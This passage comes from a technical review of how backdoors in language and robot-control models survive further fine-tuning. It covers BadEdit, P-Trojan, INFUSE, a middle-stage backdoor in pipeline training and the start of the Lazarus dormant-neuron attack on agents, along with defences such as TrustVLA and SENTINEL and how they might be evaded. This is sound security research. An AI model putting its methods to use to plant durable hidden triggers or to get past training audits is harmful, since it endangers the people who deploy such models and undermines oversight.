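| BadNet-CE | 100 → 91 → 15 | 100 → 4 → 17 | 100 → 77 → 29 |
| BadEdit | 69 → 48 → 51 | 53 → 54 → 52 | 49 → 53 → 55 |
| P-Trojan | 100 → 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

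BadEdit's persistence after the second round was 51/69, or 74%, on the smallest model, although Cui and colleagues describe it as close to 100% on all three. On the other two it was 98% and 112%, and they report the 112% as 100%. The apparent strengthening, a rise of six points in ASR, is probably noise. All the ASRs are whole percentages, as they would be if each test used 100 inputs, and a six-point difference could then easily be chance.

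On Llama-3.2-1B, BadNet-CE's trigger succeeds 100% of the time at release and BadEdit's 49%. After the first round of fine-tuning, the success rates are 77% for BadNet-CE and 53% for BadEdit. BadEdit has the higher persistence, 100% against 77%, but BadNet-CE's backdoor still works more often. After the second round, BadEdit succeeds more often, at 55% against 29%.

BadEdit's true success rate may have been lower still. The other three attacks aimed to make the model refuse to answer, which a clean model would hardly ever do when asked about a film review. For BadEdit, Cui and colleagues kept the original target, the label "Negative". About half of SST-2's reviews are negative. If the test included them, a clean model would have an ASR of about 50% both before and after fine-tuning, and therefore a persistence of about 100%. All six of BadEdit's ASRs after fine-tuning are between 48% and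 55%. Cui and colleagues give no ASR for a clean model, so it is unclear how much of BadEdit's success was due to the trigger. Li, Song and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on positive reviews.

Other researchers have also found BadEdit weaker on newer models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tried it on Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. They counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly and whose label was not already the target. In that order, the ASRs were 20.7%, 1.7% and 10.9% on SST-2, and 0%, 40.0% and 0% on AGNews. They suggest that newer models are deeper, so later layers dilute an edit to two MLPs. But these three models have 16, 28 and 36 layers, fewer than GPT-2 XL's 48, so depth can't be the whole explanation. Some of the models also performed poorly on clean text. Llama-3.2-3B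 classified only 49.9% of SST-2 reviews correctly, no better than guessing.

*DualEdit* (2025) reports higher figures for BadEdit on a different task, making models comply with harmful requests. BadEdit's ASR was between 46% and 67% on three models, including Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Without the trigger, the edited models complied with 6% to 24% of the same requests.

### P-Trojan: a durable backdoor in the whole model

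P-Trojan lasted at least as well as BadEdit and had nearly twice its ASR on the two larger models, although it does not confine its changes to any layer. What it optimises is the trigger. The attacker searches for a string of tokens that makes learning the backdoor as similar as possible to learning the clean task, as measured by

similarity = (G_b · G_c) / (‖G_b‖ ‖G_c‖)

G_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss and G_c is the gradient of the clean task's loss, both with respect to the last layer's output vectors. The similarity is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Once the attacker has the trigger, they plant the backdoor by ordinary training on clean and poisoned examples.

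RIPPLe uses the same idea, but it keeps the trigger fixed and penalises conflict between the gradients while training the weights, whereas P-Trojan searches for a trigger that causes little conflict.

In one comparison, an ordinary BadNet trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and its ASR fell from 100% to 70% after training on clean reviews. P-Trojan's trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%. Two triggers are too few to establish the cause, but BadNet-CE is a useful control. Its trigger was also found by a search, but that search aimed for easy learning instead of agreement between gradients. Its ASR after both rounds was no higher than 29% on any model, so searching for a good trigger is not enough to make a backdoor last.

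Cui and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much fine-tuning can raise the backdoor's loss. The limit is lower when the gradients are aligned, but it rises with the square of the size of the weight change, so it guarantees little after a large update. The derivation also assumes that the model stays good at the original task. The attack still worked in several variations. The ASR was 98% when the two rounds were reversed, and a backdoor planted with mathematics problems instead of film reviews still had an ASR of 100%.

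Durability therefore doesn't require a local change, and a durable backdoor can still be detected. BadActs, a defence that looks for unusual activations, flagged 99% of inputs containing P-Trojan's trigger, but also 10% of clean ones. Cui and colleagues did not test BadActs on BadEdit, so there is no comparison with a localised backdoor.

### What happens when users freeze layers

Developers who fine-tune a model for a new task often want it to keep its old abilities. They can mix examples of the old task into the new training data, which is called data replay, or they can freeze part of the model. Cui and colleagues froze the embeddings and the layers nearest the input, a method from *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025).

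They compared these options on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a P-Trojan backdoor, during the second round of fine-tuning. The last three columns give accuracy on clean data. All figures are percentages.

| Second round | ASR | Film reviews | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training all weights | 67 | 80.8 | 46.0 | 45.8 |
| Training all weights, with replay | 100 | 87.8 | 41.0 | 46.2 |
| Freezing the lower layers | 100 | 95.0 | 58.2 | 9.8 |

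Without replay or freezing, P-Trojan lost a third of its success, so its perfect score on this model in the earlier table depended on replay. The replayed reviews helped preserve the backdoor even though they were clean, as expected from the agreement between gradients.

Freezing preserved the backdoor completely too, even though P-Trojan's changes are not confined to the frozen layers. One reason may be that the model learned so little from the new data, as its programming score shows, that it probably changed less overall. Freezing also preserves behaviour that developers want to keep. In *Spurious Forgetting*, training a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples designed to undo its safety training raised its rate of complying with harmful requests to 99.8%, but only to 1.2% when the six lowest layers stayed frozen. Freezing layers to protect a model's existing behaviour is therefore likely to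 protect any backdoor as well, so fine-tuning done this way doesn't count as an attempt to remove one.

How much further training weakens a backdoor like BadEdit's may depend on which layers the user freezes. None of these studies tested this directly, and the evidence from edited facts conflicts. Wen and Zhang edited facts in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL and then trained only five consecutive layers at a time. The edited facts faded most when those five were centred on layer 10, so freezing the edited layer helped preserve the edit.

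Cheng and colleagues found the opposite in Llama 2. They used AlphaEdit, a relative of MEMIT, to write 1,000 facts into the model, and all the edits succeeded at first. After they fine-tuned every layer, 90.6% still worked. The figure was 57.8% when they trained only the edited layers, and 60.3% when they froze those and trained only the others. They suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each one, which disrupts an edit that depends on several layers working together. The two experiments differ in the model, the editing method and the number of edits, so a user who doesn't know how an attacker edited a model can't predict whether freezing a given layer will protect the backdoor or help break it.

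## Poisoning the modules that fine-tuning changes least

An attacker doesn't know how a user will fine-tune a model, but can fine-tune clean copies in several likely ways and see which modules hardly change. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, used this approach to plant a backdoor in OpenVLA-7B, a robot-control model built on a language model. Their attack, INFUSE, trains only the modules that changed least. They compared it with poisoning the whole model and with poisoning only the modules that changed most.

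### Which modules were stable

OpenVLA-7B receives a camera image and a written instruction, such as to put a bowl on the stove, and produces the movements of a robot arm. The version that Zhou and colleagues examined has five main modules:

- The vision backbone processes the camera images.
- The vision projector converts the results into vectors that the language model can read.
- The language model, Llama 2 7B, processes these vectors together with the instruction.
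- The proprio projector converts the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, into another vector for the language model.
- The action head, an MLP, converts the language model's final vectors into movements.

They fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of simulated tasks and on recordings from a real robot, then measured how far each module had moved. The simplest of their three measures is the average change per weight,

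D = (1/N) Σ |θ_after − θ_before|

where the sum runs over the module's N weights. The second measure counts a change for more if the error on robot tasks is sensitive to that weight. The third runs the same inputs through the module before and after fine-tuning and compares the activations. They put the three measures on a common scale, averaged them and chose the modules with the lowest scores.

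The stable modules were the vision backbone, the vision projector and the entire language model. Their weights changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those of the action head and the proprio projector. INFUSE treats all the layers of the language model as one module, so it doesn't single out early layers. It isn't very localised either, since it may change everything except the action head and the proprio projector. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which introduced this version of OpenVLA, the action head has 151 million weights and the proprio projector 17 million. Together they make up about 2% of the model.

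The usual training method may explain much of the gap. According to *AVA-VLA* (2025), developers train the action head and the proprio projector in full but train only LoRA adapters for the vision backbone and the language model. If the simulated users did the same, the language model was stable partly because they trained only its adapters, and a user who trained all its weights might weaken the backdoor more.

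### What survived the user's fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor while training the model on one set of tasks from LIBERO, a robot simulator. The trigger was an everyday object in the scene, such as a blue mug. They then fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean demonstrations from four other LIBERO sets. Their ASR measures how far the trigger makes the robot fail:

ASR = (1 − t/t₀) × (n/n₀)

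Here t and n are the backdoored model's success rates with and without the trigger, and t₀ and n₀ are those of a clean model. The first factor is high if the robot fails when the trigger is present. The second lowers the score if the backdoored model is also bad at ordinary tasks.

The table gives averages over the four sets after clean fine-tuning, in per cent.

| Modules poisoned | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | ASR | Range of ASR |
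|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 95.4 | – | – |
| Stable modules (INFUSE) | 95.0 | 3.1 | 95.3 | 91.3 to 99.9 |
| Whole model | 92.2 | 53.3 | 42.2 | 25.7 to 61.1 |
| Heavily changed modules | 85.3 | 82.9 | 10.8 | 3.8 to 18.4 |

Even the 10.8% overstates how much of the third backdoor remained. On one set of tasks, that model succeeded 76.0% of the time without the trigger and 77.5% with it, so the trigger did not lower its success. The formula still gives an ASR of 15.3% because it measures against a clean model, which succeeded 96.6% of the time. Comparing each model's success with the trigger to its own success without it gives average drops of about 97% for INFUSE, 42% for the whole-model backdoor and 3% for the one in the heavily changed modules.

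The comparison gives attack success rates only after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the three backdoors started out equally strong. A backdoor confined to the action head and the proprio projector may have been weak from the beginning, since neither module receives the camera image directly. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reproduced INFUSE in *TrustVLA* and tested it before and after clean fine-tuning. On two sets of tasks, the robot failed all 500 attempts with the trigger both times.

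Whole-model poisoning did much worse than INFUSE, even though it can change everything that INFUSE changes. Presumably the training put part of the backdoor in the action head, where the user's fine-tuning overwrote it. INFUSE keeps the action head fixed, so the language model has to learn to produce vectors that a normal action head turns into bad movements. After fine-tuning, the user has another normal action head, which may well respond to those vectors similarly. If this explanation is right, the backdoor survives partly because fine-tuning changes the language model only slightly, but also because the backdoor works with an ordinary action head.

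INFUSE also lasted well in two other robot models, with average ASRs of 85.9% and 91.7%, and on a real robot arm, with 79.8%. BadVLA, an earlier attack, had ASRs of 45.2%, 39.4% and 36.6% in the same tests. But the three-way comparison covered only OpenVLA. The real arm also completed only 28.3% of its tasks without the trigger, so its ASR depends on relatively few successes that the trigger could prevent.

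More generally, this ASR counts any failure as a success for the attacker, whether or not the robot still made the particular wrong movements that the poisoned demonstrations taught it. In one arm path that Zhou and colleagues plotted, fine-tuning had partly corrected the deviation. The attacker's chosen movement may therefore survive fine-tuning less well than the failure does.

### Defences against INFUSE

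Zhou and colleagues tried two defences that alter the camera image. Heavy JPEG compression reduced the ASR from 95.3% to 87.5%, and adding random noise reduced it to 91.5%. Neither is a strong test of this backdoor, because it responds to a whole mug, which is still recognisable in a poor image.

Their third defence, ΔW auditing, resets some of the model's modules to try to remove the backdoor. Resetting 20% of them still left an average ASR of 90.4%. When Fu and colleagues reset the 20% of modules that differed most from those in a clean copy, the average ASR fell to 60.1%, ranging from 20.9% on one set of tasks to 98.9% on another. They measured ASR against the defended model's own success without the trigger, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. The same reset left BadVLA's ASR at 99.9%.

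Ranking modules by how much their weights have changed is a doubtful way to find this backdoor, because the user's own fine-tuning changes some modules a lot. Zhou and colleagues suggest looking for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning, but the language model barely changes in a clean model too, which is why they chose to poison it. Fu and colleagues also tried fine-pruning, but on the one set of tasks they tested completely, the robot then failed every attempt, even without the trigger.

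Their own defence, TrustVLA, monitors activations while the robot works. It converts each layer's vectors into scores for possible output tokens and uses these to estimate how uncertain the model is about each region of the image. The uncertainty varied across regions in ordinary scenes but became nearly uniform when a trigger was present. When TrustVLA detects an abnormal pattern, it searches for a small region whose removal restores the normal pattern, then paints over that region before the robot acts.

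TrustVLA detected the trigger in all 2,000 triggered runs with INFUSE and raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean ones. Painting over the suspicious region reduced the average ASR to 2.2%. With BadVLA, TrustVLA detected the trigger in 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs, and the ASR after the repair was 7.0%. Poisoning the stable modules therefore gave INFUSE no apparent protection against this kind of inspection, although the two attacks differ in more than where they plant the backdoor. The defender needs some clean runs for calibration but doesn't have to know the trigger. The repair works only if the trigger occupies a small part of the image, and Fu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who design a backdoor to evade TrustVLA.

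### One clean update, layer by layer

Zhan and colleagues use the approximation behind RIPPLe to explain why clean training weakens a backdoor. In shorter notation, a training step of size η on the user's clean data changes the backdoor loss by approximately −η(b · g), where b is the gradient of the backdoor loss and g is the gradient of the loss on the clean data.

An inner product is a sum over individual weights, so it can be split by layer:

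change in backdoor loss ≈ −η(b₁ · g₁ + b₂ · g₂ + … + bₙ · gₙ)

Suppose a model has three layers with two weights each, the step size is 0.01, and the attacker changed only layer 1.

| Layer | b | g | b · g | Change in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.1 | −0.001 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (−0.5, 0.2) | −0.1 | +0.001 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | (−4, 3) | −11 | +0.110 |

The total change is +0.11. If the backdoor loss was 0.10 before the update, it is now 0.21. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the attacker's output, so that probability has fallen from about 90% to 81%.

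Layer 1 hardly changed, as the attacker intended, and the small change it did undergo slightly strengthened the backdoor. Nearly all the damage to the backdoor came from changes in layer 3, which the attacker never touched. Layer 3's backdoor gradient isn't zero, because the signal from layer 1 has to pass through layer 3 to affect the output. Putting a backdoor in a stable module limits the damage that fine-tuning does inside that module, but changes in later modules can still weaken the backdoor. In BERT, for example, the early layers kept responding to the trigger, but the retrained upper layers often outweighed them.

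The direction of an update matters as well as its size. If layer 3's clean gradient had been (3, 6), the layer would have changed more than in the table, but the inner product would have been 2 × 3 − 1 × 6 = 0, so to a first approximation the update would not have weakened the backdoor. This may be how INFUSE survives large changes to the action head, since learning to turn the language model's vectors into accurate movements needn't conflict with the backdoor. Zhou and colleagues' three measures would not show this, because they describe how much a module changes on clean tasks and don't include the backdoor's gradient.

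### Where the approximation fails

The formula describes one small step, but a user takes thousands during fine-tuning. If the gradients in the example stayed the same for ten steps, the backdoor loss would reach 1.20 and the probability would fall to about 30%. In practice, both gradients change after every step, and a change in one layer alters the gradients in the others, so the total change in the backdoor loss is no longer the sum of the layers' separate contributions.

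The formula is also least informative for a backdoor that the attacker has trained very thoroughly. The backdoor loss is then near its minimum, where b is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no change whatever the user does. The actual change depends on how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum. The formula omits this effect, which grows with the square of the step.

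In practice, optimisers such as Adam rescale the update for each weight, so the model doesn't move exactly along −g. The ASR also depends on which output the model produces, so the backdoor loss can rise for some time without changing that output, and then a small further rise can make the backdoor fail.

### Which training stages erased the backdoor

Zhan and colleagues used the formula to identify two properties that might help a backdoor survive supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on examples of good answers. One is its initial strength, measured by how low the backdoor loss is. The other is its compatibility with clean training,

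C = (b · g) / ‖b‖

which is positive when a clean update reduces the backdoor loss. They made many versions of one backdoored coding model that differed mainly in strength or mainly in compatibility, then fine-tuned each on clean data. With compatibility close to zero, the weakest versions had an ASR of 23% afterwards and the strongest up to 95%. Among versions of similar strength, higher compatibility generally meant a higher ASR, but not always. The two properties are hard to vary separately, so these results don't show exactly how much each one contributes.

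Zhan and colleagues made their reinforced backdoor with PersistBD, a method that trains for both properties before release. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it raised compatibility from −0.079 to +0.016. After clean fine-tuning, the reinforced backdoor's ASRs were 21%, 74% and 37% in the 3-, 7- and 30-billion-parameter models, compared with 8%, 20% and 7% for the ordinary backdoor. PersistBD doesn't choose stable layers, and the original backdoor came from training all the weights, so, like P-Trojan, it made a backdoor more durable without confining it to part of the model.

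Nearly all the erasing happened during supervised fine-tuning. After the reinforcement learning that followed, which rewarded the model for solving coding tasks, the reinforced backdoors had ASRs of 22%, 76% and 36%. With the trigger at the earliest possible point, the ordinary backdoor's ASR in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, and the reinforced backdoor's ASR in the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 34% to 42%. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so chance could account for much of these increases.

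Reinforcement learning may have preserved the backdoors only because it changed the models less. It used a hundredth of the learning rate of supervised fine-tuning and ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning is inherently worse at removing backdoors. Zhan and colleagues also caution that their formula doesn't predict the effects of reinforcement learning.

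How much further supervised fine-tuning weakened the ordinary backdoor depended on the data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, another 3,100 updates on the same examples reduced the ASR only from 20% to 17%. The researchers then started from a point near the end of that run and made 3,100 updates on new examples, which reduced the ASR to 2%. The new examples were records of failed attempts at coding tasks, whereas the old ones recorded only successful attempts, so novelty may not be the only reason for the larger drop. Zhan and colleagues did not establish whether the model was still as useful afterwards.

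The choice of data also had a large effect in another comparison. In an earlier version of the experiment, some of the tasks used to plant, test and remove the backdoor overlapped. The ordinary backdoor's ASR after fine-tuning was 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smallest, compared with 20% and 8% in the later version. The tests of strength and compatibility come from the earlier version.

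Planting the backdoor in the largest model reduced the number of problems it solved on a standard coding test from 101 to 20 out of 300, so an attentive developer might have noticed something wrong before training it.

### From robot control to text models

A text model has no exact equivalent of the action head and proprio projector, the modules that INFUSE avoids. BERT comes closest, because the user trains a new classifier on top of it. In a chat model, the attacker would have to choose among the language model's layers, all of which INFUSE classifies as stable.

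Those layers aren't all equally stable, though. In the 13-billion-parameter text model OLMo 2, Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the early layers' weights very little, and that the changes grew steadily with depth after the middle layer. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) also found that weights changed most in the upper layers. But changes in the middle layers best predicted improved performance, so larger weight changes don't necessarily matter more.

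The parts that stay stable also depend on the user's data. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025), the embedding table and the output layer changed most, presumably because the model had to learn an unfamiliar script. In this case, an attacker could not have relied on everything near the input staying fixed.

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct evidence from text models, though for a different kind of training called federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. Its attack plants a backdoor through a few of those devices while avoiding the individual weights that the other devices' training changes most. In a small next-word predictor of an older design, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds of further training, and Neurotoxin's after 67. The method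 helped only when the share of weights it avoided was small.

INFUSE also avoids only about 2% of its model. Confining a backdoor to a much smaller part of the model doesn't seem to have the same benefit. In the BadEdit experiments, clean fine-tuning almost completely removed a backdoor trained into just the first five layers of GPT-2 XL. For text models, then, there is some evidence that keeping a backdoor out of the few weights that later training changes most helps it last, but INFUSE gives little reason to expect that a backdoor confined to a few layers would last longer than one spread through the rest of the model.

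## Poisoning one stage of a model trained by several parties

The attacker in INFUSE could choose which modules to poison. An attacker who joins a group training a model together may not have that choice, because each participant may hold only some of the layers.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model into stages, which are blocks of consecutive layers, and assigns each stage to a different computer. In decentralised training, the computers belong to separate people or organisations, who can together train a model too large for any one participant's hardware. The main alternative is data parallelism, in which every participant holds the whole model, trains it on different data and shares the resulting update. Large projects often combine the two, with several participants holding copies of each stage.

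### What a middle participant can see

Suppose that four participants each hold four layers of a 16-layer model. The first participant receives the training text, looks up the embeddings and runs layers 1 to 4. The result is the residual stream at layer 4, one vector per token, which goes to the second participant. In the notation that Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, use for this process, each stage computes

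Xᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ₋₁; θᵢ)

where Xᵢ₋₁ is what the previous stage sent and θᵢ are the stage's own weights. The last participant compares the model's predictions with the training text and calculates the loss. Gradients then travel back through the stages in reverse order, and each participant uses them to update their own layers.

A participant in the middle therefore receives only vectors from one neighbour and gradients from the other. They don't see the model's input or output text, though the vectors and gradients may reveal something about it. But they have complete control over their own weights, and their neighbours see only the vectors and gradients those weights produce.

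*Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) points out that the next participant cannot tell whether the vectors it receives have been tampered with. With only one pipeline, nobody else computes the same vectors, so there is nothing to compare them with. The paper tested an attack that corrupted the values passed between stages to disrupt training. That disruption shows up in the loss, but a backdoor can be planted without disrupting training.

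### A backdoor in layers 5 to 8

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, planted a backdoor from a middle stage. They divided Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model with 16 layers, into four equal stages. The attacker held layers 5 to 8 while the parties fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. The backdoor was meant to make the model answer harmful requests whenever a trigger word appeared at the end of the prompt.

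The attacker does most of the work beforehand, on a private copy of the public model that the group will start from. They train this copy to give harmful answers when the trigger is present and safe ones otherwise, with everything except layers 5 to 8 frozen. Subtracting the original weights leaves a difference for those four layers alone:

δ = θ_backdoored − θ_base

During the group's training, the attacker adds δ to their own stage in small portions until all of it is in place. They don't need to see the finance data or influence what the other participants do. They had the whole model available when they designed δ, so they are less restricted than the term "middle participant" suggests. Like BadSeek, the finished backdoor probably relies on unaltered later layers.

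Ersoy and colleagues used another model, Llama Guard 3, to judge whether answers were safe. With the trigger, the poisoned model gave unsafe answers to 94% of harmful prompts. Without it, the model behaved much like one the group had fine-tuned without an attacker, which still gave unsafe answers to about 20% of the prompts, apparently as a side effect of the finance training. The backdoor therefore accounts for roughly 74 of the 94 percentage points. The loss on held-out finance conversations hardly changed.

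The researchers then safety-trained the finished model on safe answers to harmful requests. The attack success rate stayed above 60%, a persistence of at least 64%.

When they instead added all of δ at the start of the finance training, the safety training erased the backdoor. Both versions added the same total change to the same four layers, so the backdoor's location alone did not make it durable.

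Adding all of δ before training starts turns the group's model into exactly the poisoned copy that the attacker prepared. The backdoor did not survive in this case, so a backdoor in layers 5 to 8 of a downloaded model should not survive either if a developer fine-tunes the model on finance and then gives it safety training.

It isn't clear why adding the difference gradually helped. *Backdoor in the Middle*, a blog post from Gensyn, where two of the researchers work, reports that adding it all at once caused a huge spike in validation loss. The finance training then had a large error to correct, which may have damaged the backdoor. Timing could also matter, because the gradual attacker was still adding portions after training had begun, so less training remained to weaken the completed backdoor.

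Ersoy and colleagues did not plant the same backdoor in all 16 layers for comparison, so their results don't show whether confining it to one stage made it more or less durable, or harder or easier to notice. They tested one small model and one stage. They say in their abstract that the attack works whatever the model is learning, but their experiments used only the finance dataset. The safety training was also gentle, with a tenth of the learning rate of the finance training, and the effect of such training on backdoors varies widely with its settings.

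The attacker must also know which layers they will hold. Ersoy and colleagues suggest preparing a separate difference for every possible stage. Long and colleagues' system would make this harder, because it assigns stages at random without revealing which is which. It also repeatedly applies random transformations to the weights on either side of each boundary. These cancel out when the whole model runs, but a difference prepared for the original weights would no longer match the transformed ones. However, the participant at a stage takes part in the transformations and could apply them to the difference δ as well. Long and colleagues designed the system to stop participants from stealing the model and did not test it against backdoors.

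### Checking the messages between stages

When participants exchange complete models or adapters, each recipient can test what they receive. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which recipients prompt each LoRA adapter, share their findings and vote on whether to reject it. In networks with one attacker, this reduced the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. Nobody can prompt layers 5 to 8 in isolation, because their inputs and outputs are vectors.

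Lu and colleagues suggest having a second computer repeat each stage's work and compare the results. This could expose the backdoor if the second computer kept its own clean copy of the stage, since the two copies would start to differ once the attacker added the first portion of the backdoor. If it regularly copied the attacker's weights instead, it would reproduce the poisoned results. Duplicating the work also roughly halves the speed of training.

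SENTINEL avoids the duplication. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Sentinel*, place trusted computers called verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations passing through it, and another of the gradients:

m_new = β · m_old + (1 − β) · h

Here h is the latest average across all the workers at that stage, and β sets how slowly the running average changes. If β is 0.9, the old average is 10.0 and the latest value is 10.5, the new average is 10.05. The verifier compares each worker's values with the running average using several measures, such as the typical size of the difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign. It bans workers whose values are repeatedly too far from the average. The method requires most workers at each stage to be honest, and only honest workers may take part in an initial warm-up period.

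Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL on models of up to about 4 billion parameters. The table gives some results for a 0.6-billion-parameter model when a quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious.

| What the malicious workers sent | Malicious workers caught | Final loss without SENTINEL | Final loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing malicious | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Zeros instead of activations | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
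| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Activations with added noise | 92% | 3.89 | 3.83 |
| Gradients with about a tenth of the signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL caught the attacks that would have ruined the model but missed some that did little harm. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider these misses acceptable because, under the assumptions of their proof, undetected interference can move the trained model only a limited distance from where it would otherwise have ended up. But that limit gives little reassurance about a backdoor, which can leave the loss almost unchanged.

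The SENTINEL paper does not test the method on backdoors and lists them among the remaining threats. SENTINEL would probably have difficulty detecting the backdoor in layers 5 to 8. Verifiers see activations only for the training text, and the finance conversations presumably don't contain the trigger. Adding the difference gradually also gives the running average time to adjust. In Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, the attacker was the only participant at that stage, so the average would have come entirely from the attacker's activations.

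With enough honest workers at the same stage, the attacker might stand out. SENTINEL detected every malicious worker in a test where the attackers knew the method and pushed their values towards a chosen target while imitating the running average. However, that attack was much more disruptive than a backdoor, roughly doubling the final loss when SENTINEL wasn't used.

### Recomputing part of the training

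Proof-of-Training-Steps, which Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, introduced, checks whether a trainer followed the declared procedure. The trainer performs one step and gives an auditor the new weights, together with the training examples and settings they say they used. The auditor starts from the weights before that step, freezes the earlier layers and recomputes the update for only the last layer or layers. The update passes if

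‖W_auditor − W_trainer‖ < ε

where the two Ws are the auditor's and trainer's versions of those layers, and ε allows for the small differences between honest runs.

Recomputing only the last layers takes less computation than repeating the whole step, and in some cases a third of the time. Seddik and colleagues chose those layers because they found them sensitive to poisoned training examples. They fine-tuned four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on batches that the trainer claimed were clean but that contained examples with a trigger. For most of the models, the discrepancy in the output layer was clear when about 10% of a batch was poisoned. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the model that Ersoy and colleagues attacked, it was clear at 50%, although recomputing a few more layers improved detection.

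In these tests, the backdoor came from poisoned data, and training could change every weight. Seddik and colleagues did not test a change added directly to a middle stage, which a check of only the last layers could miss completely. Suppose all the participants complete an honest step, and the attacker then adds part of δ to layers 5 to 8. The last layers match the auditor's recomputation because the addition came after the step. At the next check, the auditor starts from weights that already include the addition, so the last layers match again.

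Recomputing layers 5 to 8 would reveal the mismatch, since an honest participant's training step would not produce the extra change. But an auditor who doesn't know which participant is malicious would have to recompute every stage, losing most of the saved computation. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer, which would be difficult to arrange for volunteers with different computers.

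### Backdoor-critical layers in federated learning

In federated learning, each participant trains the whole model, so an attacker can choose which layers to poison. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* that a few "backdoor-critical" layers can carry a backdoor. Most of the attacker's update can therefore look normal, which weakens defences that measure how far a whole update differs from the others. They tested image classifiers (a five-layer convolutional network, ResNet18 and VGG19). Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026) also tested image classifiers in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, so the result may not carry over to language models.

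There is some evidence that layers in language models also differ in how well they carry a backdoor. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that freezing the five layers whose representations shift most during fine-tuning hindered a backdoor more than freezing other layers did. But Lamparth and Reuel found that in GPT-2 Medium it made little difference which single MLP they froze. If some layers are much better suited to carrying a backdoor, an attacker's success in a pipeline would depend partly on which stage they received, and Ersoy and colleagues tried only one stage.

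## Lazarus: a backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) plants a backdoor in six or seven neurons of a single layer, whereas the middle participant in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment needed four layers. Microsoft published the study in November 2026. The Latin title means "Lazarus, come forth", and the attack, called Lazarus, repurposes neurons that previously did almost nothing.

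The attack targets agents, models that can run commands on a computer. When the trigger appears in the user's request or in a tool's output, the edited model writes a short command that the attacker chose, and the agent software may run it. A short command can start a much larger program, so the damage it could do depends more on the agent's permissions than on the size of the edit. The attacker has to change the weights before deployment, for example as an insider or by publishing a modified copy of an open model. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in practice (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*).

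Claude Code, an AI coding agent running the model Claude Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea in February 2026. The researchers spent the following months formalising it, testing it and developing defences.

### Dormant neurons

A set of neurons is dormant, in this study, if switching off the whole set barely changes the model's predictions on normal text. The researchers measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

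KL = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

where p(t) is the original probability that the next token is t, q(t) is the probability after the change, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The KL is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It has no intuitive unit, but √(KL/2) is an upper limit on how much probability moves from some tokens to others. An average KL of 0.001 therefore means an average shift of at most 2.2 percentage points.

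There are many such neurons. Zeng and colleagues could switch off 128 neurons in the last MLP at once and keep the average KL divergence below 0.001 in two of the three models they studied, Nemotron-Terminal-8B and Qwen3.6-27B.

A neuron is dormant if what it writes makes no difference, however often it fires. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) describes these neurons as rarely used, which is close but not exact, because a neuron that rarely fires can matter a great deal when it does. Dormancy also depends on the text used to measure it, which here consisted of agent sessions and questions about science, mathematics, programming and general facts. A neuron that seems dormant on this text might still be important for, say, a language it doesn't include.

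### One neuron for each token

The models in the study have the newer kind of MLP, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u, and one set of output weights, d. For an incoming vector x, a neuron adds

silu(g · x) (u · x) d

to the residual stream, where silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). This function works like a soft switch. If g · x is 6, it gives 5.99, and if g · x is −6, it gives −0.01, so the neuron adds almost nothing.

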